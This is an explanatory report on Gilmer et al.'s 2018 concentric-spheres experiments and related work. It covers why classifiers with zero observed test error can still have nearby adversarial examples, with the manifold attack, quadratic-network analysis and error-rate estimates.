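# Does zero test error rule out adversarial examples? The concentric-spheres argument of Gilmer et al. (2018)

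## What does it mean for a model to have zero test error?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the best-known cases, a program that labels a photograph correctly will often give a confident wrong label after a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues drew wide attention to this effect in neural networks with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found it puzzling that networks that did so well on ordinary test images would mislabel images that looked the same.

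Networks may have adversarial examples simply because they are not accurate enough. Whether a model with zero test error would have none depends on what "zero test error" means. A model that has made no mistakes on the points tested so far can still be vulnerable. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network that correctly classified 20 million random test points, then found inputs from the same distribution that it misclassified. A model that is right on every input the data distribution can produce has no adversarial examples within that distribution, though it may still fail on inputs from outside it.

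### Errors as a set of points

A classifier is a function that takes an input, say the pixel values of an image, and outputs one label from a fixed list. The inputs come from a data distribution, $p$, which fixes how likely each input is to turn up. An input made of $n$ numbers is a point in $n$-dimensional space, so any two inputs have a distance between them. The error set, $E$, is the set of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and Gilmer and colleagues attach two numbers to it:

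$$\mu(E) = \mathbb{P}_{x \sim p}[x \in E], \qquad d(E) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[d(x, E)].$$

The true error rate, $\mu(E)$, is the probability that a fresh input from the distribution lands in the error set $E$. The distance to the nearest error, $d(E)$, is the straight-line (ℓ2) distance from an input to the closest point of $E$, averaged over inputs. The puzzle of adversarial examples is that accurate models have both a small $\mu(E)$ and a small $d(E)$. Instead of $d(E)$, work on defences usually reports the share of inputs that have an error within some chosen distance ε. On the data that Gilmer and colleagues studied, the distance to the nearest error hardly varies from one input to another, so $d(E)$ is close to the ε at which half the inputs have an error within that distance.

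In a two-dimensional version of the task, the data lie on two circles with the same centre, half on a circle of radius 1 and half on one of radius 1.3. Each point's label is the circle it lies on. (Gilmer and colleagues used the same set-up with spheres in 500 dimensions.) A classifier can be a closed curve, with every point inside it classified as "inner" and every point outside it as "outer". If the curve stays in the gap between the circles, the classifier makes no errors. If the curve dips inside the inner circle in one place, a short stretch of that circle falls on the wrong side, and this stretch is the error set. When the error set takes up 1% of the inner circle, the average distance to it from a random point on that circle is about 1.25, compared with a diameter of 2, so most points are far from any error.

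Gilmer and colleagues proved that on a sphere in many dimensions, an error set covering even a small fixed fraction of the sphere lies close to almost every point. Pictures like this one give the mistaken intuition that rare errors are far from most points.

The data lie only on the two circles, never in the gap between them. Researchers call the surface or region where the data lie the data manifold. A changed input is on-manifold if the data distribution could still produce it, and off-manifold otherwise. Off-manifold mistakes add nothing to $\mu(E)$ because such inputs have probability zero, but an attacker who is free to move the input anywhere can still use them.

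### No errors observed, and no errors

The measured test error is the share of mistakes a model makes on a finite set of test points. It can differ from the true error rate, which no test can measure directly, and this difference becomes very important when the measured error is zero.

Suppose a model with true error rate $\mu$ is tested on $N$ independently drawn points. It gets all of them right with probability $(1-\mu)^N$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $\mu$ gives roughly $3/N$, because $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$. With any larger error rate, the model would get every point right less than 5% of the time, so $3/N$ is a 95% upper bound on the true rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Medical researchers use it for side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool the results of medical studies, presents it with a warning that detecting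 no harmful events does not show that a treatment cannot cause them. The guide also tells reviewers to ask how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, which is worth asking of machine-learning benchmarks too.

A model that makes no errors on 10 million test points could therefore still have a true error rate of up to about 3 in 10 million, at the 95% confidence level. Gilmer and colleagues drew 10 million points from each of their two spheres, so this bound applies to each sphere separately, and the bound for both together is about 1.5 in 10 million. They describe the error rate as below 1 in 10 million, which is a slightly stronger claim than the test supports at the 95% level, since a model with exactly that rate would classify all 20 million points correctly about one time in seven. Elsewhere they write, more carefully, that the error rate is unknown and that they have only a statistical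 upper bound.

Random testing can't show that an error rate is zero rather than tiny. Bounding the rate at one in a trillion would take three trillion test points without an error, and the true rate could still be above zero. The bound also applies only to new inputs drawn at random from the same distribution as the test points. An attacker instead searches for errors, and the bound doesn't limit how quickly that search will succeed.

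Even a true error rate of exactly zero does not, in theory, rule out adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial inputs might have extremely low probability and yet be dense, as the rational numbers are among the real numbers, so that a test set would almost never include one even though virtually every test point has one next to it. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy into a classifier that sorts real numbers into positive and negative and is right on every irrational number and wrong on every rational one. A real number picked at random is irrational with probability 1, so $\mu(E) = 0$ and no amount of random testing will catch a mistake. But every real number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, so $d(E) = 0$ as well.

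Tanay and Griffin built this example to cast doubt on the suggestion behind it, since there is no obvious reason training would produce such a strange decision rule. An ordinary network could not behave this way on the spheres. Its output varies continuously with its input, so if it is clearly wrong at one point of a sphere, it is also wrong on a small patch around that point, and the patch has positive probability. The example is still useful because it shows that an empty error set is the condition that rules out adversarial examples by logic alone. A zero error rate is a slightly weaker condition, and a test that finds no errors is much weaker than either.

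### Three definitions of an adversarial example

So far, this report has used the word "wrong" without defining it. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) concedes that the field has no standard definition of adversarial examples. Goodfellow prefers a definition that covers any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake, with no requirement that the change be small. The spheres argument concerns the older sense, in which the attacker starts from a normal input and moves it a short way. That sense has three versions, depending on what one compares the model's output with.

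Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) compare the three definitions in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. Here, $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the changed input, $h$ is the model's output and $c$ is the true label. The last two columns of the table apply each definition to a point that starts on the inner circle, where the model labels it correctly, and moves 0.3 straight outwards to the outer circle.

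| Definition | $x'$ is an adversarial example if | Model outputs "outer" (correct) | Model still outputs "inner" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error region | $h(x') \neq c(x')$ | no | yes |
| Prediction change | $h(x') \neq h(x)$ | yes | no |
| Corrupted instance | $h(x') \neq c(x)$ | yes | no |

Because the move changed the true label, the three conditions disagree. Under prediction change and corrupted instance, a model that correctly changes its output has an adversarial example here, and a model that still outputs "inner" has none. The third condition gives the opposite results. If the same point instead moves a short way along the inner circle, all three conditions agree. The true label is still "inner" and so was the model's original output, so each condition is met exactly when the new output is something else.

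Diochnos and colleagues give general conditions under which the definitions agree. The corrupted-instance definition matches the error-region definition whenever small changes to an input don't change its true label. The prediction-change definition also requires the model to have classified the original input correctly. Both conditions usually hold for photographs with invisible changes, so the choice of definition makes no difference in much of the literature.

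When the conditions fail, the numbers can differ greatly. Diochnos and colleagues analyze a family of problems in which the inputs are random strings of bits and the true rule outputs "yes" when every bit on some list is 1. For example, the true rule might have ten bits on its list, while the learned rule requires those ten and forty more. The two rules disagree on only about one string in a thousand. An attacker has to set all fifty bits to 1 to change the learned rule's output from "no" to "yes", which takes about 25 flips on average. Making the learned rule wrong takes only about 5 flips, because once the ten bits are 1, the true answer is "yes" and the learned rule still outputs "no". Measuring robustness by prediction change therefore overstates it by a factor of about five.

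Whether a model with zero error can be fooled depends on the definition of adversarial risk. Diochnos and colleagues point out that when $h$ and $c$ are the same function, error-region robustness is infinite, since no change of any size can produce a misclassified input. Under the other two definitions, the same perfect model can still have a high risk. Gilmer and colleagues implicitly use the error-region definition, since their $d(E)$ is the distance to an actual mistake.

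The error-region condition is usually impossible to check in practice, because nobody has true labels for the changed inputs. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) adopts the corrupted-instance definition partly for this reason. On the spheres, anyone can check the condition by computing the length of the input vector, which is a large part of the appeal of such an artificial dataset.

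Later definitions include the condition about labels from the start, but they differ on how to treat inputs outside the data distribution. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) treats a slightly altered photograph as lying outside the distribution of photographs, and counts it as an adversarial example if its true class is unchanged but the model misclassifies it. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also requires the true label to stay the same, but excludes any change that takes the input outside the classifier's domain, arguing that the classifier isn't required to label anything there. A model with no errors on the data manifold could therefore have many adversarial examples or none, depending on how far beyond the manifold one expects it to be right.

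### What researchers believed in early 2018

Gilmer and six co-authors at Google Brain posted *Adversarial Spheres* in January 2018, and it appeared that year as a workshop paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). In September they posted a revised version under the longer title about high-dimensional geometry. The ICLR abstract describes a "fundamental tradeoff" between test error and distance to the nearest error. In the September abstract, they describe a bound and stress that it does not depend on the model. Many researchers still cite the work by its first title.

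When the paper appeared, researchers had proposed several explanations for adversarial examples but had not agreed on one. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the most influential one, which is that neural networks are too linear. A linear model multiplies each input coordinate by a weight and adds the results. If every coordinate shifts by a tiny ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the output changes by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With thousands of coordinates, that sum can be large even though no single coordinate changes noticeably. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same method to work on them, and this gave them a fast way to make adversarial examples. They also thought it explained why an example made against one network often fools another.

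Later evidence has weakened the strict form of the linear account. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks that are exactly linear within each of many small regions, and found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different regions. The line between them crosses many regions, more than a line in a random direction does. A looser version of the account may still hold, because a function can have many such boundaries along a line and bend only a little at each.

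Another common view was that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, in parts of the input space that training did not cover. Several defences started from this view. Other researchers suspected that the cause was weight matrices that stretch some directions too much, or a poor choice of non-linear function. Some tried to make networks robust by distilling a large network into a smaller one, but later attacks showed that this did not help.

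Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that there is still no consensus on why adversarial examples exist. They review the competing theories and place Gilmer et al. among those who attribute adversarial examples to high dimensionality.

Gilmer and colleagues objected to an assumption shared by the explanations of 2018, that adversarial examples must come from some flaw in the architecture or training procedure. This assumption is hard to test on photographs because nobody can write down their distribution or say where a perfect classifier's boundary would be. For two concentric spheres, both the distribution and the boundary are easy to specify.

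## How did a network with no observed errors turn out to be vulnerable?

The network classified 20 million random points correctly because the regions where it goes wrong are so small that none of those points landed in them. Gilmer and colleagues found those regions by starting from ordinary points and repeatedly moving each one in whatever direction made the network do worse. On average, they reached a mistake after a fairly short move.

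### The dataset

The data are the 500-dimensional version of the two circles, with half the points on a sphere of radius 1.0 and half on one of radius 1.3. To draw a point, Gilmer and colleagues took 500 independent values from a normal distribution and divided the resulting vector by its length, which puts it on the inner sphere. For the outer sphere, they then multiplied the result by 1.3. The vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so the points are spread uniformly over each sphere.

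A perfect classifier only needs to compute the length of the input and answer "outer" if it is more than 1.15. Any threshold between 1.0 and 1.3 would work, and 1.15 is the midpoint. The network has to learn this from examples. Its input is the 500 coordinates, and the training data doesn't identify length as the quantity that matters.

Gilmer and colleagues knew the distribution exactly, so they could sample as many new points as they wanted. They could also make the task harder by adding dimensions, and build models provably able to represent a perfect boundary. Because every point of length 1.0 or 1.3 is on the data manifold, they could test the idea that adversarial examples lie off it.

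Gilmer and colleagues say they chose the radius of 1.3 arbitrarily and did not explore in detail how the gap between the spheres affects the results.

### Training and random testing

The main experiment used a network with two hidden layers and 1,000 hidden ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training ran for a million steps with 50 newly drawn points at each step, so the network trained on 50 million different points and had no fixed training set to memorise. Its average loss (the penalty that training is meant to reduce) fell below one billionth on fresh points as well.

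Gilmer and colleagues then tested the network on 10 million points from each sphere. It classified all of them correctly, which would usually count as solving the problem in machine learning.

### The manifold attack

To look for mistakes on the spheres themselves, they designed what they call the manifold attack. Given a point $x$ with label $y$, it looks for a point $\hat{x}$ that makes the network's loss $L$ as large as possible while keeping the same length:

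$$\max_{\hat{x}} \; L(\theta, \hat{x}, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\hat{x}\|_2 = \|x\|_2 ,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, which stay fixed. The search is a form of projected gradient descent (PGD), and it goes as follows:

1. Start at a random point on one of the spheres.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This is the direction in which a small move raises the loss fastest.
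3. Take a step of size 0.01 in that direction. The point usually leaves the sphere slightly.
4. Rescale the point to its original length, which puts it back on the sphere.
5. Repeat up to 1,000 times.

Gilmer and colleagues stopped at the first misclassified point when looking for nearby errors. They ran all 1,000 steps to find the worst errors, which could move the point far around the sphere. The point's distance from the origin stays fixed, so its true label never changes and any misclassification is an error on the data manifold.

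The attack found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from the nearest error to a point on the inner sphere. When Gilmer and colleagues drew 10,000 random points on that sphere, even the closest pair were 1.25 apart. A typical point is therefore much closer to an error than to any other point in a sample of that size. More training didn't help, because the distance to the nearest error levelled off early at around 0.18.

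This figure is an estimate of the average distance to the nearest error, and the true average can't be greater. Finding the exact nearest error is computationally intractable in general, and a gradient search may find one that is farther away.

### Two-dimensional slices

A plane through the centre of the spheres intersects them in two concentric circles, so a picture of the plane shows where the network is right and wrong on each circle. Gilmer and colleagues drew three such pictures.

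In a plane spanned by two random directions, the network's boundary is almost ideal, close to a circle halfway between the two spheres. When one of the directions points to an error found by the full 1,000-step search, the boundary is stretched far out along that direction. The network still confidently classifies some points more than 2 units from the centre as "inner", though they are well beyond the outer sphere. When both directions point to such errors, the network misclassifies the whole outer circle.

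Random points almost never come near the circle of errors, because a point near it would need almost all of its length in two particular directions out of 500. The length of a random point's projection onto any given plane is typically only about 6% of the point's distance from the centre, since two directions account for about 2/500 of the squared length. The near-ideal random slice and the perfect test score both reflect the network's behaviour in typical directions, and the errors are in unusual ones.

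### The effect of dimension

The same kind of network did not have this problem in low dimensions. In two dimensions, it made no errors on the circles after training on 100 points. Gilmer and colleagues repeated the main training procedure in 10 to 100 dimensions, in steps of ten, and attacked each network from 100 random starting points.

| Dimensions | Result of the manifold attack at the end of training |
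|---|---|
| 10 to 90 | no errors found |
| 100 | average distance to the nearest error about 0.7 |
| 500 | average distance to the nearest error about 0.18 |

The networks below 100 dimensions may still have errors. A failed attack is better evidence against errors than a clean random test, because an attack searches for them, but it shows only that one search method found none from 100 starting points. Gilmer and colleagues also make this point.

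The table also can't show how much of the drop from 0.7 to 0.18 is due to geometry alone. The networks may have had different true error rates, and all of them soon became too accurate for random testing to measure the difference. Separating the two effects requires a theorem that fixes the error rate and varies only the dimension, and Gilmer and colleagues also proved such a theorem.

### Is 0.18 a small distance?

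A distance of 0.18 is small compared with the distance between samples. Moving that far along the inner sphere turns a point by about 10 degrees around the centre, while two random points are usually about 90 degrees apart.

But the average distance to an error isn't small compared with the distance between the classes. The outer sphere is 0.3 away from any inner point, and the best possible boundary is 0.15 away. An attacker who can leave the sphere can therefore change a perfect classifier's output with a smaller move than it took, on average, to fool this network. In 100 dimensions, the average distance to an error was 0.7, more than twice the distance to the other class.

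A change of 0.18 to an input of length 1, or 18% of its length, would not be small on a photograph either. On a plain mid-grey image, it is like moving every pixel up or down by 23 of its 256 brightness levels, which a person would easily notice. The adversarial examples that made the subject famous involve much smaller changes.

The errors are still surprising because a point that slides along the inner sphere never gets closer to the outer one. It stays 0.3 away, and its correct label is as clear at the end of the move as at the start, so ambiguity in the input can't explain the network's failure. The experiment reproduces one central feature of adversarial examples, which is that errors too rare to show up in testing are still near typical inputs, but it doesn't reproduce the invisibility of the changes that cause them.

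### Is the task itself too hard?

Some simple learning methods fail on such data. In high dimensions, two random points on a sphere of radius $r$ are almost always about $r\sqrt{2}$ apart, which is 1.41 for the inner sphere and 1.84 for the outer one. A point on the outer sphere is only about 1.64 from a random point on the inner sphere, so a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, will label nearly every outer point "inner".

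In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) used the same distances to construct robust features. They link any two points that are closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41, which connects almost all the inner points to one another and leaves almost every outer point isolated. The features they compute from these links take one value on nearly all of the inner sphere and another on nearly all of the outer sphere. A small change to a test point doesn't change its links, so its features stay the same. They proved that the share of points for which this fails shrinks exponentially with the dimension.

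The proof shows that a modest amount of data is enough for a robust and almost perfect classifier, so the task does not make the ReLU network's errors unavoidable. But the guarantee only covers changes of up to one eighth of the gap between the spheres, about 0.04 for radii of 1.0 and 1.3. That is much less than the 0.18 at which the ReLU network failed on average, although the guarantee also covers changes that move a point off the sphere. The method also depends on a threshold that Garg and colleagues chose knowing how the data were arranged.

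Gilmer and colleagues also found that a simpler network, which squares its hidden values, learned a perfect boundary when trained on enough data.

### Errors on the opposite sphere

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found a second kind of error on similar data. They used spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions and trained a much wider network, with 100,000 hidden units, on fixed training sets of about 4,000 to 65,000 points. Its error on random test points fell steadily as the training set grew.

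They then moved every training point straight inwards or outwards onto the opposite sphere and gave it the label of its new sphere. The network misclassified every one of these points, even when there were 60,000 of them, although it had not been trained to do so.

The prediction-change definition would miss all of these errors, since the true label changes and the network's output doesn't. They are also only 0.1 away from the training data.

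Because the data are uniform on both spheres, moving each point in a random training set to the other sphere gives a set with exactly the same distribution as a new random test set. The network fails on the moved points only because it was trained on the originals. The statistical bound from a clean test relies on drawing the test points independently of the model. Points that look just as random but were chosen using the training data can give an error rate of 100%.

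Nagarajan and Kolter were mainly interested in what this means for learning theory. Many proofs that a network will do well on new data use uniform convergence, which bounds the gap between sample error and true error simultaneously for all the networks that training might produce. Here, a network with a tiny true error misclassifies every point in a sample that is as likely as any other, so no such bound can be useful. In a smaller version on Locus Lab (2019), with 100 dimensions and 1,000 hidden units, they showed that several published bounds get worse with more training data, even though the test error improves.

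In their pictures, the decision boundary bulges around each training point far enough to include the nearest part of the other sphere, which suggests a cause of the vulnerability. *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, a forum post about the work, explains that these bulges average out elsewhere, so the boundary near a new random point usually runs between the spheres, as it should.

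### Why the network fails to use length

Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021) worked out the mathematics in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, using a basic property of ReLU networks. If the layers have no biases (added constants), multiplying the input by any positive number, such as 1.1, multiplies the output by the same number. The output keeps its sign, so the label doesn't change. Such a network can classify points by direction but not by distance from the center, which is the only difference between the two spheres.

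They analysed networks of infinite width with a single bias, at the output. Let $f(x)$ be the output, with positive meaning "inner", and let $\tilde{x}$ be the point $x$ moved from its own sphere of radius $r$ to the other, of radius $\tilde{r}$. Then

$$f(\tilde{x}) = \frac{\tilde{r}}{r}\, f(x) + \left(1 - \frac{\tilde{r}}{r}\right) c ,$$

where $c$ depends on the training set and the size of the bias but not on $x$. Training brings $f$ to $+1$ on the inner training points and $-1$ on the outer ones. With radii of 1 and 1.11, an inner training point moved outwards gets the output $1.11 - 0.11c$. This should be negative, and it is only if $c$ is more than about 10.1. For an outer point moved inwards, the output is correct once $c$ passes about 9.1.

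So the network can only get all the moved points wrong, only those that started on the inner sphere, or none. Bachmann and colleagues found sudden jumps between these results in numerical tests, at the training-set sizes the theory predicts. Since $c$ grows with both the amount of data and the size of the bias, increasing either can remove the errors. Starting training with a larger output bias also removed them in an ordinary network of width 1,000.

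Bachmann and colleagues conclude that the failure comes from an unusual dataset, in which length is the only useful information, and that it doesn't carry over directly to other data. Their explanation is convincing for the moved training points, but it is less clear that it accounts for the errors that Gilmer and colleagues found. Bachmann and colleagues measured accuracy on the training points, random test points and the moved points, but did not search the spheres for other mistakes. The network with 50 million training points also had errors, even though it had no small, fixed set for its boundary to bulge around.

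A network can also miss a change of length because it has too few hidden units. *Adversarial Attack Type I* (2018), a paper about large changes that leave a model's output the same, tests a squaring network with 90 hidden units on 100-dimensional spheres of radius 0.8 and 1.0. It reports that the network is very accurate and that small harmful changes are hard to find. But 90 units can't respond to all 100 directions, so at least ten have no effect on the output. Moving an inner point by 0.6 in one of these directions, at right angles to the point, gives it a length of $\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.6^2} = 1.0$. This puts the point on the outer sphere without changing the output.

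### Low-dimensional spheres in a larger space

Real images probably have far fewer degrees of freedom than pixels. Chetan and Kwatra (2022) imitated this in *Distance Learner* by placing 50-dimensional spheres of radius 1.0 and 1.3 in a 500-dimensional space. They chose 50 because earlier estimates put the intrinsic dimension of popular image datasets below that. Their standard network made no errors on random test points, but they again found adversarial examples.

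This does not conflict with the failure of the manifold attack below 100 dimensions, because the two attacks differ. Chetan and Kwatra let the search move anywhere within a set distance of the starting point, including off the spheres, where the network had no training data. Their result therefore shows that the network was vulnerable around the data manifold, but not whether it made errors on the manifold itself.

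Chetan and Kwatra also trained a network to predict an input's distance from each sphere and choose the nearer one. It was much more robust than the standard network and about as robust as one that had undergone adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples made against the model itself. Its training included extra points at known distances from the spheres, which gave it information about the surrounding space that the standard network lacked. They tested this distance-based method only on artificial data.

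No rerun of the original experiment appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026, though writers still discuss it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, presents the result as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robustness is impossible for real images. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) credits Gilmer and colleagues with the first attempt to explain adversarial examples through high-dimensional geometry, but says they showed that such examples exist even for an optimal classifier. For errors on the spheres, this overstates the result, because an optimal rule that compares an input's length with 1.15 makes no mistakes on either sphere.

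## How can a model learn the wrong rule and almost never be wrong?

The correct rule for the spheres is to add up the squares of all 500 coordinates with equal weight. A model that gives most of them the wrong weight can still classify almost every random point correctly, because some weights are too high, others are too low, and the errors cancel. Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated this with a simpler network than the ReLU one. They could read the simpler network's mistakes from its weights, but they had to search for the ReLU network's mistakes.

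### The decision boundary

In this quadratic network, each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the input's coordinates and squares it. The network adds up the squares, multiplies the total by a number $w$ and adds another number $b$. It classifies the input as "outer" if the result is positive. If the matrix $W$ holds the hidden units' weights, the output is

$$\hat{y}(x) = w\,\|Wx\|_2^2 + b .$$

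With 1,000 hidden units and 500 input coordinates, the network has 500,002 adjustable numbers, but only 500 of them matter for the shape of its boundary. Multiplying by a matrix is the same as rotating the input, stretching it by some factor $s_i$ along each axis, and rotating it again. The last rotation doesn't change the length of the result, so it drops out. If $z$ is the input after the first rotation, the output is $w\sum_i s_i^2 z_i^2 + b$. Setting this to zero and dividing by $-b$ gives the decision boundary:

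$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1, \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{w\, s_i^2}{b} .$$

If every $\alpha_i$ is positive, this is an ellipsoid centred on the origin that extends $1/\sqrt{\alpha_i}$ along axis $i$. The network classifies points inside the ellipsoid as "inner" and points outside as "outer", so it makes no errors if the ellipsoid fits between the two spheres.

On the inner sphere, the squares $z_i^2$ add up to 1, which makes the sum $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2$ a weighted average of the coefficients. It can be more than 1 only if at least one coefficient is. On the outer sphere, the squares add up to $R^2 = 1.3^2 = 1.69$. The sum is then 1.69 times a weighted average, and it can be less than 1 only if some coefficient is below $1/1.69$, or 0.592. The network is therefore perfect on the spheres exactly when

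$$\frac{1}{R^2} \le \alpha_i \le 1 \quad \text{for every } i .$$

A single coefficient outside this range guarantees errors. If $\alpha_1$ is 1.01, for example, the point at distance 1 along the first axis is on the inner sphere, but the network classifies it as "outer".

### Three training results

Gilmer and colleagues trained the quadratic network on an unlimited supply of fresh points, as they had the ReLU network. All 500 coefficients ended up in the correct range, so the network makes no errors on either sphere. This doesn't show how it classifies inputs that an attacker moves off the spheres.

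Gilmer et al. then drew one million points and trained a network on that fixed set. It made no mistakes on 10 million new random points from each sphere, but most of its coefficients were wrong. The September 2018 version of the paper gives two sets of figures, which may describe different training runs. One has 394 of the 500 coefficients out of range and an estimated error rate of $10^{-11}$, and the other has 325 and $10^{-20}$. At either rate, 20 million random tests had almost no chance of finding an error.

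Training on a million points had failed to reach a perfect solution, but errors also appeared in another run that started the network at one. The starting network gave inner points a 0.16% probability of being "outer" and outer points a 99.94% probability, which corresponds to a spherical boundary with a radius of about 1.15, midway between the two classes. After 1,000 steps of further training, Gilmer and colleagues could find errors again. The average loss on test data had fallen, while the loss on the worst points had risen sharply.

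The training objective allows this because it doesn't count errors. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Even a correct answer has some loss, so training keeps pushing the probabilities towards 0 and 1, which can move individual coefficients out of range.

Wrong coefficients have little effect on the average loss, so the model can, as Gilmer and colleagues put it, add up incorrect numbers and get the correct answer. This happens because a random point in 500 dimensions spreads its length over all the axes. For a random inner point, the expected value of $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2$ is the average coefficient, and the sum's standard deviation is only about 6% of the standard deviation of the coefficients. If the average is near 0.8, the middle of the correct range, the coefficients can vary a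 great deal before a random point is likely to cross the limit of 1.

### Estimating a tiny error rate

An error rate of $10^{-11}$ is far too small to measure by random testing, so Gilmer and colleagues estimated it from the coefficients. A random point on the inner sphere is a vector of independent standard normal values, $u_1, \dots, u_n$, divided by its length. Substituting this into the condition $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2 > 1$ and multiplying by the squared length shows that the network makes an error when

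$$X = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\alpha_i - 1)\,u_i^2 > 0 .$$

$X$ is a sum of many independent terms, so the central limit theorem suggests that it should be roughly normal. Each $u_i^2$ has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, which gives

$$\mu = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\alpha_i - 1), \qquad \sigma^2 = 2\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\alpha_i - 1)^2, \qquad \mathbb{P}[X > 0] \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal value is below $t$. For the outer sphere, one replaces the 1 in each bracket with $1/R^2$ and asks how likely the sum is to be negative.

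This formula, from the paper's appendix, is correct. The version in the main text has $\sigma$ where it should have $\sigma^2$ and leaves out the minus sign in front of $\mu/\sigma$. Since $\mu$ is negative for an accurate network, leaving out the sign would turn a tiny error rate into one close to 100%.

Even the correct formula is unreliable for very rare errors, because the central limit theorem describes the middle of a distribution much better than its tails. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge this. They found that the estimate matched the measured error rate whenever errors were common enough to count. They also tried to prove an upper bound, but got only bounds too weak to be useful.

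$X$ follows a generalized chi-square distribution, whose probabilities can also be computed exactly. *New methods to compute the generalized chi-square distribution* (Das, 2024) provides methods and open-source software for this.

### An example with every coefficient wrong

Suppose that $n$ is 500, that half the coefficients are 0.4 and that the other half are 1.2. Every coefficient is out of range, but their average is 0.8. Let $s$ be the share of a point's squared length that lies along the 250 axes with coefficient 0.4. For a point on the inner sphere,

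$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 0.4s + 1.2(1-s) = 1.2 - 0.8s .$$

This is greater than 1 when $s$ is below 0.25, so those are the points that the network misclassifies.

For a random point, $s$ follows a Beta(125, 125) distribution, which is symmetric around 0.5 and has a standard deviation of about 0.032. An error requires a value almost eight standard deviations below the average, which has a probability of about $1.2 \times 10^{-17}$. A computer that tested a billion random inner points per second would need more than two years, on average, to find one error.

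The central-limit estimate uses $\mu = 250(-0.6) + 250(0.2) = -100$ and $\sigma^2 = 2 \times 250 \times (0.36 + 0.04) = 200$. The ratio $\mu/\sigma$ is about $-7.07$, which gives an estimated error rate of about $8 \times 10^{-13}$, more than 60,000 times the true rate.

In other cases the estimate is much too low. With one coefficient of 10 and 499 of 0.75, it gives an error rate of around $5 \times 10^{-15}$, but the true rate is about 2 in 10,000, because one unusually large coordinate is enough to cause an error. The published figures of $10^{-11}$ and $10^{-20}$ are therefore only rough.

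Errors are rare in the 0.4/1.2 example, but a typical point is not far from one. Such a point has half its squared length in each group of axes, so its component in each group has length $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71. An attacker can reach an error by shrinking the first component to 0.5 and growing the second to 0.87, which keeps the total length at 1. This rotates the point by 15 degrees and moves it a straight-line distance of $2\sin(7.5°)$, or about 0.26.

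On the outer sphere, the network is wrong when $1.69(1.2 - 0.8s) < 1$, so $s$ must be above 0.760. Here the attacker moves length in the opposite direction, from the second group of axes to the first.

| | Inner sphere | Outer sphere |
|---|---|---|
| The network is wrong when $s$ is | below 0.25 | above 0.760 |
| Exact error rate | $1.2 \times 10^{-17}$ | $3 \times 10^{-19}$ |
| Central-limit estimate | $8 \times 10^{-13}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-13}$ |
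| Angle from a typical point to an error | 15° | 15.7° |
| Distance from a typical point to an error | 0.26 | 0.355 |

An attacker who knows the coefficients can find an error for almost any point in a single step. One who doesn't can learn about them by having the network classify chosen points. Głuch and Urbanke (2020) studied how many such queries an attack would take in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*. Describing an ellipsoid in $n$ dimensions requires about $n^2$ numbers, most of them for its orientation, so they expect a number of queries proportional to $n^2$ to be enough. For 500 dimensions, $n^2$ is 250,000, far less than the roughly $10^{17}$ random tests needed to find an error by chance.

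They did not prove that such an attack exists, but they showed that the attacker needs at least on the order of $n$ queries when the errors form a single cap (a piece that a flat plane cuts off the sphere) in an unknown direction. They think the quadratic network's errors are at least as hard to locate because their shape is more complicated.

### Ignoring most of the input

Some of the coefficients can even be zero, so the network ignores those directions. Gilmer and colleagues considered a model that measures the length of only $k$ of the $n$ coordinates and compares it with a threshold. In high dimensions, those coordinates contain close to a fraction $k/n$ of a random point's squared length, so the model can estimate the full length from them. The estimate gets more reliable as $n$ grows, so the model can ignore a larger share of the input.

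Gilmer and colleagues report that a model can ignore 62% of its 2,000 input dimensions and still have an estimated error rate of $10^{-14}$. That estimate seems too low for a model of this kind. With the best threshold, the central-limit formula gives a rate nearer $10^{-10}$ for 2,000 dimensions, and the rate falls to $10^{-14}$ only at about 3,000. But even at $10^{-10}$, a test on 20 million points would almost certainly find no errors.

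Gilmer et al. also found this behaviour in a trained network. In 2,000 dimensions, a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units can respond to at most half of the directions, so it must misclassify some points. After training, its estimated error rates were $10^{-21}$ on the inner sphere and $10^{-9}$ on the outer one. They concluded that a network may need to be much larger to make no errors than to make very few.

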